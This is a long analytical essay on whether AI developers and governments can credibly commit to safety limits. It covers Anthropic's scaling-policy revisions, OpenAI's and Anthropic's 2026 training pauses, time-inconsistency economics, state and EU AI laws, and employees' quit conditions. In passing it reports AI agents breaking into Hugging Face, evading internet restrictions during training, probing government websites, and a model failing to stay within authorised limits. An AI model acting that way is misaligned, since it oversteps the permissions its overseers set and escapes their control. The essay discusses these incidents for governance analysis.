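After a year, Anthropic reviewed its own compliance and disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. Some tests left out basic elicitation techniques, such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one. In one area, it hadn't designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer mentioned in the policy. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. In the October 2024 version of the policy, it extended the deadline to six months to avoid rushing the tests.

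That may have been sensible, and few outsiders would have known about a three-day delay if Anthropic hadn't reported it. But the company responded to a missed deadline by relaxing it, and it didn't need any outsider's agreement to do so.

In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard for protecting model weights from theft, just before having to meet it. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only one group of insiders from the threats it covered, "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". On 14 May, Anthropic amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders compromised by a state. It activated its ASL-3 safeguards later that month.

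According to Karnofsky, people disagreed about what ASL-3 security meant. Some thought that even a technically skilled employee with authorised access to the weights should be unable to steal them, which he considers unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others assumed a lower standard, which he thinks the company probably met. The new footnote may therefore have clarified an ambiguous rule. But if the stricter reading was correct, Anthropic might have had to delay its next model without the footnote. Anthropic published a comparison of the old and new texts, so outsiders could see the change but couldn't block it.

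### What version 3.0 changed

By early 2026, Anthropic was struggling to show that its models were below the next threshold. On 10 February, it said that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and the assessments were more subjective than it would like. As a precaution, it published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

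| | Version 3.0, 24 February 2026 |
|---|---|
| Removed | The general commitment to pause when required safeguards weren't ready; the strictest future safeguards as requirements that Anthropic had to meet alone |
| Kept | Published links between dangerous abilities and safeguards, now partly as recommendations for the whole industry; safeguards that Anthropic plans to apply whatever its rivals do |
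| Added | A Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals; Risk Reports every three to six months; outside review of some of those reports; promises to delay that depend on what rivals do |

In its announcement, Anthropic says it made the change because nobody could tell for certain whether a model had passed a threshold, politicians had turned against regulation, and the strictest safeguards were very hard to achieve alone. It cites a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against top-priority operations by the most capable states is "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

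Anthropic could have kept the pause commitment and defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it would never have had to pause. It says this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. Retreating openly deserves some credit, because outsiders can notice and criticise it more easily than a threshold the company has quietly made meaningless.

The roadmap's goals are explicitly non-binding, and Anthropic grades its own progress towards them. They included launching ambitious research projects on information security, and keeping central records of all critical AI development and having AI search them for worrying behaviour by staff or models. On 2 April, 37 days after publishing the new policy, Anthropic announced that it had achieved two goals by launching the research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. Launching a project is easy, and Anthropic replaced that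 goal with more detailed goals for the projects themselves.

It also revised the policy several times:

- Version 3.1, in April, clarified the threshold for automated AI research. It also made explicit that Anthropic could still pause whenever it thought this appropriate.
- Version 3.2, later that month, gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust its powers over outside reviews.
- Version 3.3, in May, revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons.
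- The July version added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the policy doesn't cover.

None of these revisions restored a general duty to pause. Separately, Anthropic widened the channels for employees to report possible violations and let them ask about a suspected violation informally. These changes may help staff hold the company to the text, although the text now requires less of the company.

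### Karnofsky's case for the change

When Karnofsky worked with METR on the idea in 2023, he hoped such policies would make companies hurry to build safeguards, let them try out practices that regulators could later require, and help people agree about the risks. He says a long voluntary pause was never a core goal. He would have proposed a far less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat any loosening as dishonourable.

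Karnofsky thinks a rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later only if the people who made it predicted the future well, and otherwise makes it harder to do the right thing. He gives the example of security, where the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its weights, and especially on limiting how fast data could leave its network, since a file of weights is very large. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but worries that it drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general.

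Later evidence fits that worry. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by the end of November 2026. But chief executive Dario Amodei said that searches using AI were finding problems on this scale across the industry, so a different policy might not have prevented them.

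Karnofsky also argues that people who must meet a requirement they find unreasonable follow its wording but ignore its purpose, and may come to resent safety work in general. He wants policies that reduce risk as much as possible for each unit of "business pain" because he expects burdensome rules with modest benefits to provoke a backlash, not because he values profit for its own sake.

Karnofsky's evidence that a reachable target can motivate a company comes from ASL-3, which required Anthropic to block requests for help with weapons even when users tried to trick the model (jailbreaking). Researchers built filters, and other staff had to run them cheaply inside the products, handle complaints about blocked innocent requests, decide which customers could have exemptions, and get partner companies to run the same filters. Many of these people were busy and had their own views about what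 was dangerous. Karnofsky believes they would not have managed it without something like the policy, though he isn't sure the result justified the effort.

Nothing similar happened with ASL-4. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that models would cross the next thresholds within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then, short of a pause that might last for years. The goals felt "daunting and abstract". Staff could either pursue long shots or improve security gradually and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon.

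This is a good argument against using an unreachable standard to motivate people, but a weaker one against using such a standard to stop them. If a company can't protect a model it believes is dangerous, a rule against training that model is supposed to apply even if it doesn't motivate anyone. The critics and Karnofsky disagree mainly about whether Anthropic should ever have bound itself to stop in that situation.

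Karnofsky thinks the company shouldn't have paused alone, since careless rivals would have taken the lead. A lone pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting, but he expects that for a long time the evidence will remain too ambiguous for this to work. He accepts that such a pause could one day be the best option, but he objects to promising it in advance.

### Was it a broken promise?

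Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. Karnofsky points out that the company had specifically warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. Anthropic announced the change, gave reasons, and made the change before declaring that any model had reached the higher thresholds. On the policy's wording alone, the change is hard to call a breach.

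People rely on what a company leads them to expect. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. An engineer who joined because of the pause commitment would have given up other jobs for something Anthropic could remove without her consent. A clause allowing revisions would be an adequate defence in court, but she could still reasonably feel misled.

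The timing also counts against Anthropic. The company kept the commitment while the required safeguards were manageable, and dropped it when it expected them to become very burdensome. Odysseus's ropes would have been little use if he could have untied them on seeing the Sirens' island. Karnofsky says that he was correcting design flaws, and that neither a new belief that current models were highly dangerous nor fresh disappointment about regulation prompted the change. That may be true, but the main flaw he identified was that the commitment might soon require Anthropic to stop.

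Karnofsky asks people to judge each revision on its merits, without presuming that a change is bad. This is fair advice for outsiders, who gain little from a looser rule, but it is riskier inside the company, where the people judging the merits want to build the next model. The main benefit of binding oneself in advance is a presumption against loosening the rule. Even Williams and Freund, the GovAI commentators who preferred the rewrite, saw that it had made weaker safeguards the default.

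Part of the old commitment survives. Amodei writes that he believes Anthropic can build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Anthropic would notice that it was wrong, or why it would then stop. His doubt is well founded, because the only trigger for stopping is now the belief of people who have a great deal to lose by changing their minds, and such beliefs are prone to motivated reasoning.

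Mowshowitz also thinks AI companies are already falling short of a newer promise. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that AI companies must improve their models more slowly, and Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI followed. By early December, according to Mowshowitz, both companies were letting evaluators in but withholding some of that access to protect their intellectual property.

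### OpenAI's stops

In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached "Critical", the top level for cyber abilities in its Preparedness Framework. It stopped internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls.

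OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in some of its latest models' reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. The company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. On 1 September, it declared that Astra had reached the Critical level. This led the company to reserve the model's full cyber abilities for a small group, but it didn't prevent the release, which began two days later.

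A broader pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an agent got around its internet restrictions during training on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused other training and testing of its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, which they also weren't supposed to do.

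OpenAI also shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters reported that it did so because, in tests, the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026).

NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) covers an essay that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published on 30 November. They wrote that the September pause had come at a "real competitive cost", and complained that OpenAI had to make such decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. The same worry led Anthropic to drop its pause commitment.

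The essay itself, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, argues for limits on how far superintelligent AI may surpass people. OpenAI says it would rather never build such a system than build one that costs humanity control of its future. It suggests defining the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has promised to publish its own figures. A published measure could make a threshold harder to reinterpret. But Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports several gaps:

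- The essay sets no first limit.
- It names nobody to check compliance, and gives no consequence for ignoring a limit.
- OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning.
- OpenAI calculates its figures from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them.

### Anthropic's delay

Amodei published his essay a few hours before OpenAI's. He announced that Anthropic had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that Anthropic had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had. He says no incident, or credible concern about one,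 had prompted this.

So Anthropic adopted the standard at about the same time it found that it fell short of it. At least by Amodei's account, no earlier rule forced the delay. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* quotes him saying the company will extend the delay "if we are not satisfied" by January. He gave no test for deciding whether the company should be satisfied.

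Anthropic does seem to have given something up by delaying. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders. It also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

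Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when pretraining starts. A reader of StanislavKrym's post similarly asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be using the pause for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that someone inside the company would probably expose a fake pause.

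Better evidence that the delay was real comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing. Tech Trenches notes that the company had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" there on 26 October. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something. An outsider still can't tell how firm the November plan was. Anthropic could fix this next time by giving its embedded evaluators a dated training plan before it decides on any delay, much as scientists preregister a study.

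Tech Trenches also points out that Anthropic kept releasing products. It launched Claude Opus 5.5 in September and two more models on 9 November, ten days before the listing, though it was withholding some newer models from general release until its filters against misuse improved. Anthropic may have lost more from an earlier delay. In October, Amodei wrote on X that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up a significant part of a several-month lead.

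Anthropic has also set a rule for models it hasn't built yet. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment and wants the law to impose a longer wait on every developer. The rule is closer to self-binding than the pretraining delay is, because Anthropic chose the length of the wait before knowing which model it would hold up. It is easy to check whether 14 days have passed but harder to tell which research the rule forbids, since Anthropic may still use the model for alignment, security and safety. A team that trains models to find software flaws could call its work security research, even though that work might also make the next model more capable.

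| Decision | What prompted it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August training pause | The Hugging Face attack, with a possible Critical rating | Two weeks of some training; largest run held until 28 August |
| OpenAI's limits on Astra | A threshold in its existing framework | Full cyber abilities available to only a small group |
| OpenAI's September pause | Agents evading restrictions or probing websites | A "real competitive cost", with no figure |
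| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Results of internal safety tests | A planned October release |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | Its own new standard | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Its own new rule | Two weeks of capability research with each frontier model |

Only the limits on Astra clearly followed from a threshold the company had written down beforehand. In every case, the company could have reversed its decision without an outsider's permission.

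Karnofsky's supporters can fairly say that Anthropic didn't need a pause commitment to make it delay. His critics can reply that a leading company evidently can stop alone for six weeks and survive. But the old policy might have required a pause of years, so the delay doesn't settle whether Anthropic could have survived keeping it. OpenAI's record is less reassuring, because most of its stops came after its agents had already misbehaved, and stopping after an incident works only if people can recover from the first serious one.

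### The share price on 30 November

Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on the day Amodei announced the delay, while the Nasdaq Composite index gained 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). The shares were already climbing, though the essay may have helped. EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026) reports a gain of roughly 11% on the previous trading day and another 3% before Monday's opening. The index provider MSCI was about to add Anthropic to its global indexes, which forces funds tracking them to buy the shares.

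The Chinese financial site 中财网, in *AI安全框架与MSCI纳入提振Anthropic股价* (2026), reports that several investment banks had just begun covering Anthropic with buy recommendations and price targets of up to $135. It also suggests that Amodei's safety proposals reassured some investors. Even so, The Standard's *Anthropic secures Nasdaq 100 spot after volatile post-IPO ride* (2026) notes that the stock had fallen below the offer price after a strong opening, then recovered.

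Tech Trenches concludes that investors did not see the six-week delay as a drawback. The rise in the share price can't establish that, because investors had known about the delay since the prospectus appeared five weeks earlier, and the shares might have risen more without the delay.

As many as 303 million restricted securities could become eligible for sale on 15 December, so some holders had an immediate interest in the share price. That isn't evidence that Anthropic timed the essay to raise the price. But because the shares rose, we can learn little from the delay about how Anthropic's leaders would decide if caution were visibly making them poorer.

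## Whether governments can bind their successors on AI

A law could hold an AI company to a limit even when its leaders would make more money by exceeding it. But the legislators who pass a law can also repeal it, and a later government may have its own reasons for wanting the next model released.

### Why a well-meaning government breaks its word

In a 1977 paper, *Rules Rather than Discretion*, the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that a government can do worse by choosing the best policy each year than by keeping to a rule. One of their examples is houses on a flood plain. Suppose, to use invented numbers, the houses are worth 5 more to their owners there than on higher ground, floods would cause 50 in damage, and a levee costing 20 would prevent that damage.

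A government that decides each year will build the levee once the houses are there, since spending 20 to prevent 50 of damage is clearly right. People foresee this and build by the river. The country gains 5 and spends 20, so it is 15 worse off. If people believed the government would never build a levee, nobody would risk 50 of damage to gain 5, and the country would lose nothing.

This is time inconsistency without temptation or bias. The government wants the same thing throughout and judges correctly each time, but other people act on their forecast of what it will do. The same could happen with AI if a government announces that it will withdraw any model that lacks the required safeguards. If hospitals already depend on a model when inspectors find that it lacks them, withdrawing it may do more harm than good. A developer who expects this has a reason to sign up hospitals quickly.

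### Agencies, constitutions and treaties

The usual remedy in monetary policy is an independent central bank, whose officials don't face the next election. In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries and found that those with more independent central banks had lower inflation, without visibly slower growth or higher unemployment. Alex Cukierman and two colleagues found that in developing countries, legal independence predicted inflation poorly. How often the government replaced the bank's governor predicted it better, presumably because a governor whom politicians can easily dismiss isn't independent in practice, even if the bank is independent by law.

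These are correlations, and Adam Posen argued that countries with a strong financial lobby against inflation tend to get both independent central banks and low inflation. Bennett McCallum's objection was more basic. He argued that delegation only relocates the problem, because the government that gave the bank its independence can take it away.

Constitutions are harder to change than ordinary laws. Germany added a limit on government borrowing to its constitution in 2009, and changing it takes a two-thirds vote in both houses of parliament. In March 2025, after an election, the parties that wanted to loosen the limit for defence and infrastructure did so in the outgoing parliament, partly because they would not have had two thirds in the new one. Under a treaty, foreign governments can also object, but many treaties let a country leave. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty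 in 2002 after giving the required six months' notice.

An ordinary statute has less protection. On the traditional view in Britain and the United States, one legislature cannot bind the next, so a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to repeal a law has no force. But in a 2002 article, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argued that nothing in the US Constitution clearly forbids such clauses, and that legislatures routinely bind their successors by borrowing money, signing contracts and confirming judges for life.

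Critics reply that a debt leaves the next legislature with less money but still free to choose its policies, while an entrenched statute takes that choice away. A party about to lose power could also lock in its programme by one vote. John McGinnis and Michael Rappaport proposed allowing entrenchment only when a law passes by the same large majority that it requires for repeal. That would stop narrow majorities from entrenching laws, but it wouldn't help with legislators' ignorance of how AI will develop, which seems to me the bigger problem. Anthropic revised its definition of a "highly capable" model twice within five months, and a law that needed two thirds of Congress for each such revision would soon have an outdated definition.

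### The deficit law that Congress undid

Congress tried to bind itself with the Gramm-Rudman law of 1985. It set a maximum deficit for each year, falling to zero in 1991, and ordered automatic spending cuts if the forecast deficit was too far above the target. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that the official assigned to trigger the cuts could not do so, because Congress had the power to remove him. In 1987, Congress gave that job to the White House budget office and moved the targets.

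| Budget year | Target set in 1985 | Target set in 1987 | Actual deficit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $172 billion | | $221 billion |
| 1987 | $144 billion | | $150 billion |
| 1988 | $108 billion | $144 billion | $155 billion |
| 1989 | $72 billion | $136 billion | $153 billion |
| 1990 | $36 billion | $100 billion | $221 billion |
| 1991 | Zero | $64 billion | $269 billion |

The cuts depended on a forecast, so the government could avoid them by assuming strong growth, or by moving a military payday from one budget year into another. If the deficit later exceeded the forecast, the law required no further cuts. By autumn 1990 the law required cuts so large that hardly anyone in Congress wanted them, and Congress replaced the targets.

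Gramm-Rudman may have done some good, since the deficit fell after 1986. It limited the deficit, which depends on the economy as well as on Congress. Its replacement, which lasted until 2002, limited things that Congress itself decides, such as annual spending and new tax cuts. An AI law could likewise forbid particular acts, such as releasing a model before it passes a test, instead of setting a target for overall risk.

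### When a company's promise becomes a legal duty

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest AI developers to publish a frontier safety framework and comply with it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company may still change its framework at any time without anyone's consent, but if the change is material, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

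So Larkfield would break the law if it released a model over its published limit, but it could legally raise the limit on Monday and release the model on Tuesday, as long as it published an explanation within a month. Even breaking the law might cost it only $1 million, while an early release was worth $50 million in the earlier example. Anthropic also wrote a separate document to satisfy California's law, so its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary.

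New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it follows California's law closely, including on rewriting frameworks, but allows a penalty of up to $3 million for repeated violations. Illinois's SB 315 also tries to give such frameworks legal force, and the main question there too is whether anyone outside the company must agree before it loosens a limit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state bills with foreign and voluntary rules, and finds some agreement on the broad outline but not on key definitions or which companies to cover.

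The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. One way to show compliance is to follow the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. A signatory may rewrite its framework, but it must record what changed and why, and send the full text to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The Act's requirements still apply after the change, and the AI Office can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. Of these laws, the AI Act comes closest to letting an outsider reject a weakened framework, though only if the AI Office is willing to use its powers.

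### Europe postpones its own deadline

The AI Act was also due to impose duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, from 2 August 2026, but a law postponing them came into force six days earlier, on 27 July. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses like these and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

The European Commission proposed the delay mainly because the technical standards companies needed weren't ready and many countries hadn't yet named the authorities who would enforce the rules. It also wanted to reduce costs for European businesses. Under its first proposal, the duties would have started once it confirmed that the standards were available, or on the new dates at the latest. The Parliament and national governments chose fixed dates instead.

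The excuse that standards were late was at least easy to check, and the same law added bans on AI-generated intimate imagery, so the EU wasn't loosening everything. But there was no new evidence that the high-risk uses were safer than legislators had thought. A company that spent money to comply by August gained little over one that counted on a delay. Like the people building by the river, companies may now expect the government to give way again. Fixed dates are clear, but the EU will face the same problem if the standards are late in 2027.

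### A limit the regulator will still want to keep

*Technology Speed Limits*, a June 2026 paper by the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, describes a kind of rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon. The paper considers a company that can scale up a technology but can't scale it back down. People learn about the technology's dangers by using more of it and by waiting. The company cares less about harm to others than society does, or gains more than its share if things go well, and it may know things that the regulator doesn't.

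The regulator could tax the company or cap how far it may go by each date. Koh and Sanguanmoo find that an adaptive cap, which moves as the regulator learns more, gives the regulator the best guaranteed outcome, whatever the company might know or want.

An invented example shows why the regulator keeps to it. A technology has an 80% chance of being safe. It brings a benefit of 10 a year if it is safe and causes harm of 30 a year if it isn't. Waiting a year will reveal whether it is safe.

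| Choice | Value to society over two years | Value to a company that counts only a third of the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Scale up now | 2 × (8 − 6) = 4 | 2 × (8 − 2) = 12 |
| Wait, then scale up only if safe | 8 | 8 |

The company would scale at once, so the regulator caps it for a year. After that, the regulator lifts the cap if the news is good and keeps it if the news is bad, which is what it would want to do at that point anyway. But if it had made an unconditional promise to allow scaling after a year, it would want to break that promise if the news was bad, and if it had imposed a permanent ban, it would want to lift the ban if the news was good.

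Koh and Sanguanmoo call a policy time-consistent if, after anything that might have happened so far, the regulator can find no replacement that does at least as well in every case it still thinks possible and better in some. They describe three ways a policy can fail this test:

1. The company changes its behaviour now in order to influence the rules later.
2. The regulator rules out some of the cases that its policy was designed for.
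3. The technology grows, and the regulator loses its reason to follow through.

The adaptive cap passes the test because each cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself with the information it has. A company's decision to go slower than the cap only helps, because it keeps open the option of stopping. When the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the adaptive cap is the only policy that passes the test and gives the best guarantee.

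So Kydland and Prescott's problem doesn't arise, because the regulator never has to threaten something it would later regret doing. But the model assumes that the regulator wants what society wants and that the company can't ignore the cap. A regulator under pressure from lobbyists could misread the evidence and adjust the limit on that basis. The theorem gives a good reason to let limits change with the evidence, but it doesn't show who should be trusted to change them.

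### Promises between states

A government may also need to convince other countries that it will restrain itself. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use very powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. A rival that believed the United States could do this might attack first, even if it turned out to be technically impossible.

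A public promise is one option, but it has two problems. The first is the power shift problem. AI might increase American power so much that penalties for breaking the promise, which seem large today, would look trivial. An aggressive government could therefore make the promise, wait, and break it. The second is the type shift problem. A government's intentions can change, either because new people take office or because power changes the people already there, so a sincere promise from today's president is weak evidence of what a later president will do.

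American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the United States gained from it. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would make the threatening act very difficult or impossible.

They think restraint becomes more feasible when rivals are unsure what will happen. Suppose a rival would risk war if it saw more than a 10% chance of being destroyed. If the rival is certain that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage, the United States must persuade it that the chance of misuse is at most 10%. If the rival thinks there is a 50% chance that such an advantage is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, a 40% chance of misuse is low enough (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1). That makes the rival easier to reassure, but nobody knows what probabilities a real government would assign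 or how much risk it would accept.

Governments may also be able to remove the option of training frontier AI. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of an interdisciplinary research group propose that governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models, and allow only chips that run approved models. As the old chips went out of use, a later government that wanted to restart the race would need new ones to be manufactured. The group members think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. This would bind later governments much more tightly than a statute would, and the main objection is that the pause would be hard to reverse if it proved to be a mistake.

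### Who would enforce the autumn 2026 proposals?

President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. According to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable, so an auditor might find a breach that no court could punish.

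In November, Pachocki proposed common limits that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached "a certain concrete milestone". He would base the limits partly on perplexity, the measure that Altman and Brockman's essay also suggests. A model that typically gives the correct next piece of text a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would forbid developers to go below some figure.

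Like the adaptive cap, this limit would move when people learned something relevant. But Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki gave no starting figure or date. Someone would also have to decide when researchers had reached the milestone, and every developer would have an interest in the answer. *An Alien Mind*, AInauten's summary of an essay Pachocki published in September, reports that he wants auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce company commitments. Until they do, developers would have to police each other. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic calls for AI pause button to let humans take stock* (2026) quotes a June post in which Anthropic conceded that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos".

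Amodei wants Congress to require a waiting period before a company can use a much more capable model to help build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, says the wait would be 60 to 90 days and that government agencies or licensed testers could block both releases and internal training. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), which is hostile to the plan, reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei also wants legal thresholds that stop companies from training or releasing models without matching improvements in safety.

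| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Who could loosen it |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Nobody with legal power | The signatories |
| Pachocki's common limits | Nobody named in the proposal | The developers, by declaring the milestone reached |
| Anthropic's own 14-day wait | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Amodei's legal waiting period | A government agency | Congress, or an agency that never extends it |
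| Amodei's power to block training | Agencies or testers they license | Congress, or testers who pass everything |

The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic's voluntary wait is far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that AI goes through six more generations after it starts improving itself. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would add roughly 12 to 18 months, a much more serious delay.

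A longer wait is harder to keep if other countries don't wait. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that the American lead over China, which he puts at rarely more than six to 12 months, limits how far democracies can slow down. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length and Chinese developers kept going, a six-month lead would last for two waits of 90 days, and a 12-month lead for about six waits of 60 days. A later Congress could then repeal the wait for the same reason that Anthropic gave for dropping its pause commitment. But companies can do other useful work while they wait, so each wait would probably use up less of the lead than this calculation assumes.

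The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts the plans that OpenAI and Anthropic published in June. The evaluator in OpenAI's plan couldn't block a release, whereas the regime Anthropic proposed could. In discussing OpenAI's plan, the paper also warns that most of what such a regime needs to work doesn't exist yet, including agreed thresholds and institutions to do the assessing.

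Freedom Bunker quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who objects that the regulator is the plan's single point of failure. He has a point, since officials could favour a release to beat China or block a safe model for fear of blame. The experience of central banks suggests giving the regulator a fixed term and protection from dismissal, but a regulator that is too hard to overrule could keep a bad limit in place.

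*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei wants a federal law to be mainly a floor, so that states can be stricter in most areas. This would add some protection, because California's and New York's rules would still apply if a later Congress weakened the federal law. If the federal law instead overrode state rules, weakening it would loosen the limits in every state at once.

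A new law would need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Business Standard reports that he opposes broad restrictions, though Democrats won control of Congress in November. The same requirements would make the law hard to repeal. But a president who disliked it might not need to repeal it if he could appoint officials who never blocked a model or extended a waiting period.

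## Deciding in advance when to resign

If neither the company nor the government holds Larkfield to its limit, an employee who objects can still resign. She may find this harder than she expects, because by the time Larkfield breaks the limit, she may own shares and count her colleagues as friends, and each breach may look only slightly worse than the last. She can write a quit condition, a note of what would make her leave, before this pressure builds up.

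### Writing a usable condition

A researcher on Larkfield's safety team might begin with "I'll leave if Larkfield stops taking safety seriously." She could stay for ten years without ever having to admit that this had happened. A more usable version would be:

> If Larkfield releases a model that completed ten or more of the 50 break-ins, on the safety team's first count, and the listed protections aren't running, I will give notice within 14 days. Ruth has a copy of this and will ask me about it on the first Monday of every quarter. I will keep nine months' living costs in a separate account.

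The words "first count" keep the argument about outdated software from deciding whether she stays. She needs the 14-day deadline because of her shares. If they vest every quarter, she is never more than three months from the next batch, so she always has a reason to wait a little longer.

Ruth should own no Larkfield shares and must be able to tell whether the event has happened, which is difficult if the count is confidential. The researcher could instead choose a colleague who is allowed to see the count, but he would be under the same pressures as she is. Or she could pick an event anyone can observe, such as a release without a published safety report.

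The quarterly meeting is also the time to revise the condition, as long as the event hasn't happened. With the savings, she can leave before finding another job. A discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Selling out to AI companies is bad*, includes similar suggestions for AI lab staff, such as living well below their salary and keeping friends outside the company.

Some good reasons for leaving are hard to define as a single event. Lizka's *Remembering Joseph Rotblat* offers a template that separates red lines, which would definitely make the writer leave, from red flags, which would make the writer consider it very seriously. Lizka's own notes include learning something that badly damages her trust in the people in charge, and seeing important sources of criticism closed off. At Larkfield, a red flag could lead to a long talk with Ruth instead of a resignation.

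Ruth can't resign on the researcher's behalf, so little besides embarrassment would stop the researcher from ignoring the note. The researcher could add a penalty by promising to give away any shares that vest after Larkfield crosses the line. That would also remove one of her reasons for staying.

### Evidence from if-then plans

Psychologists have studied plans of the form "if X happens, I will do Y," mostly for much smaller decisions. Peter Gollwitzer calls them implementation intentions. He thinks they help people notice X when it happens and respond without deliberating again.

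In 2006, Gollwitzer and Paschal Sheeran combined 94 tests and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, so a typical person with such a plan did better than about 74% of people without one. In a 2024 review of 642 tests, Sheeran, Gollwitzer and a colleague found average effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Plans worked better when people used the if-then form, rehearsed the plan and were strongly motivated to reach the goal.

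Some large field experiments have found smaller effects or none. In 2011, Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported on a company that mailed its employees reminders about free flu vaccinations. About 37% of employees whose reminder included a prompt to write down a date and time got vaccinated, compared with 33% of those whose reminder had no such prompt. Mariana Carrera, Heather Royer and colleagues, who also ran the study of gym contracts, studied 877 gym members and asked some of them to schedule their visits for the next two weeks. Scheduling made essentially no difference to how often they went.

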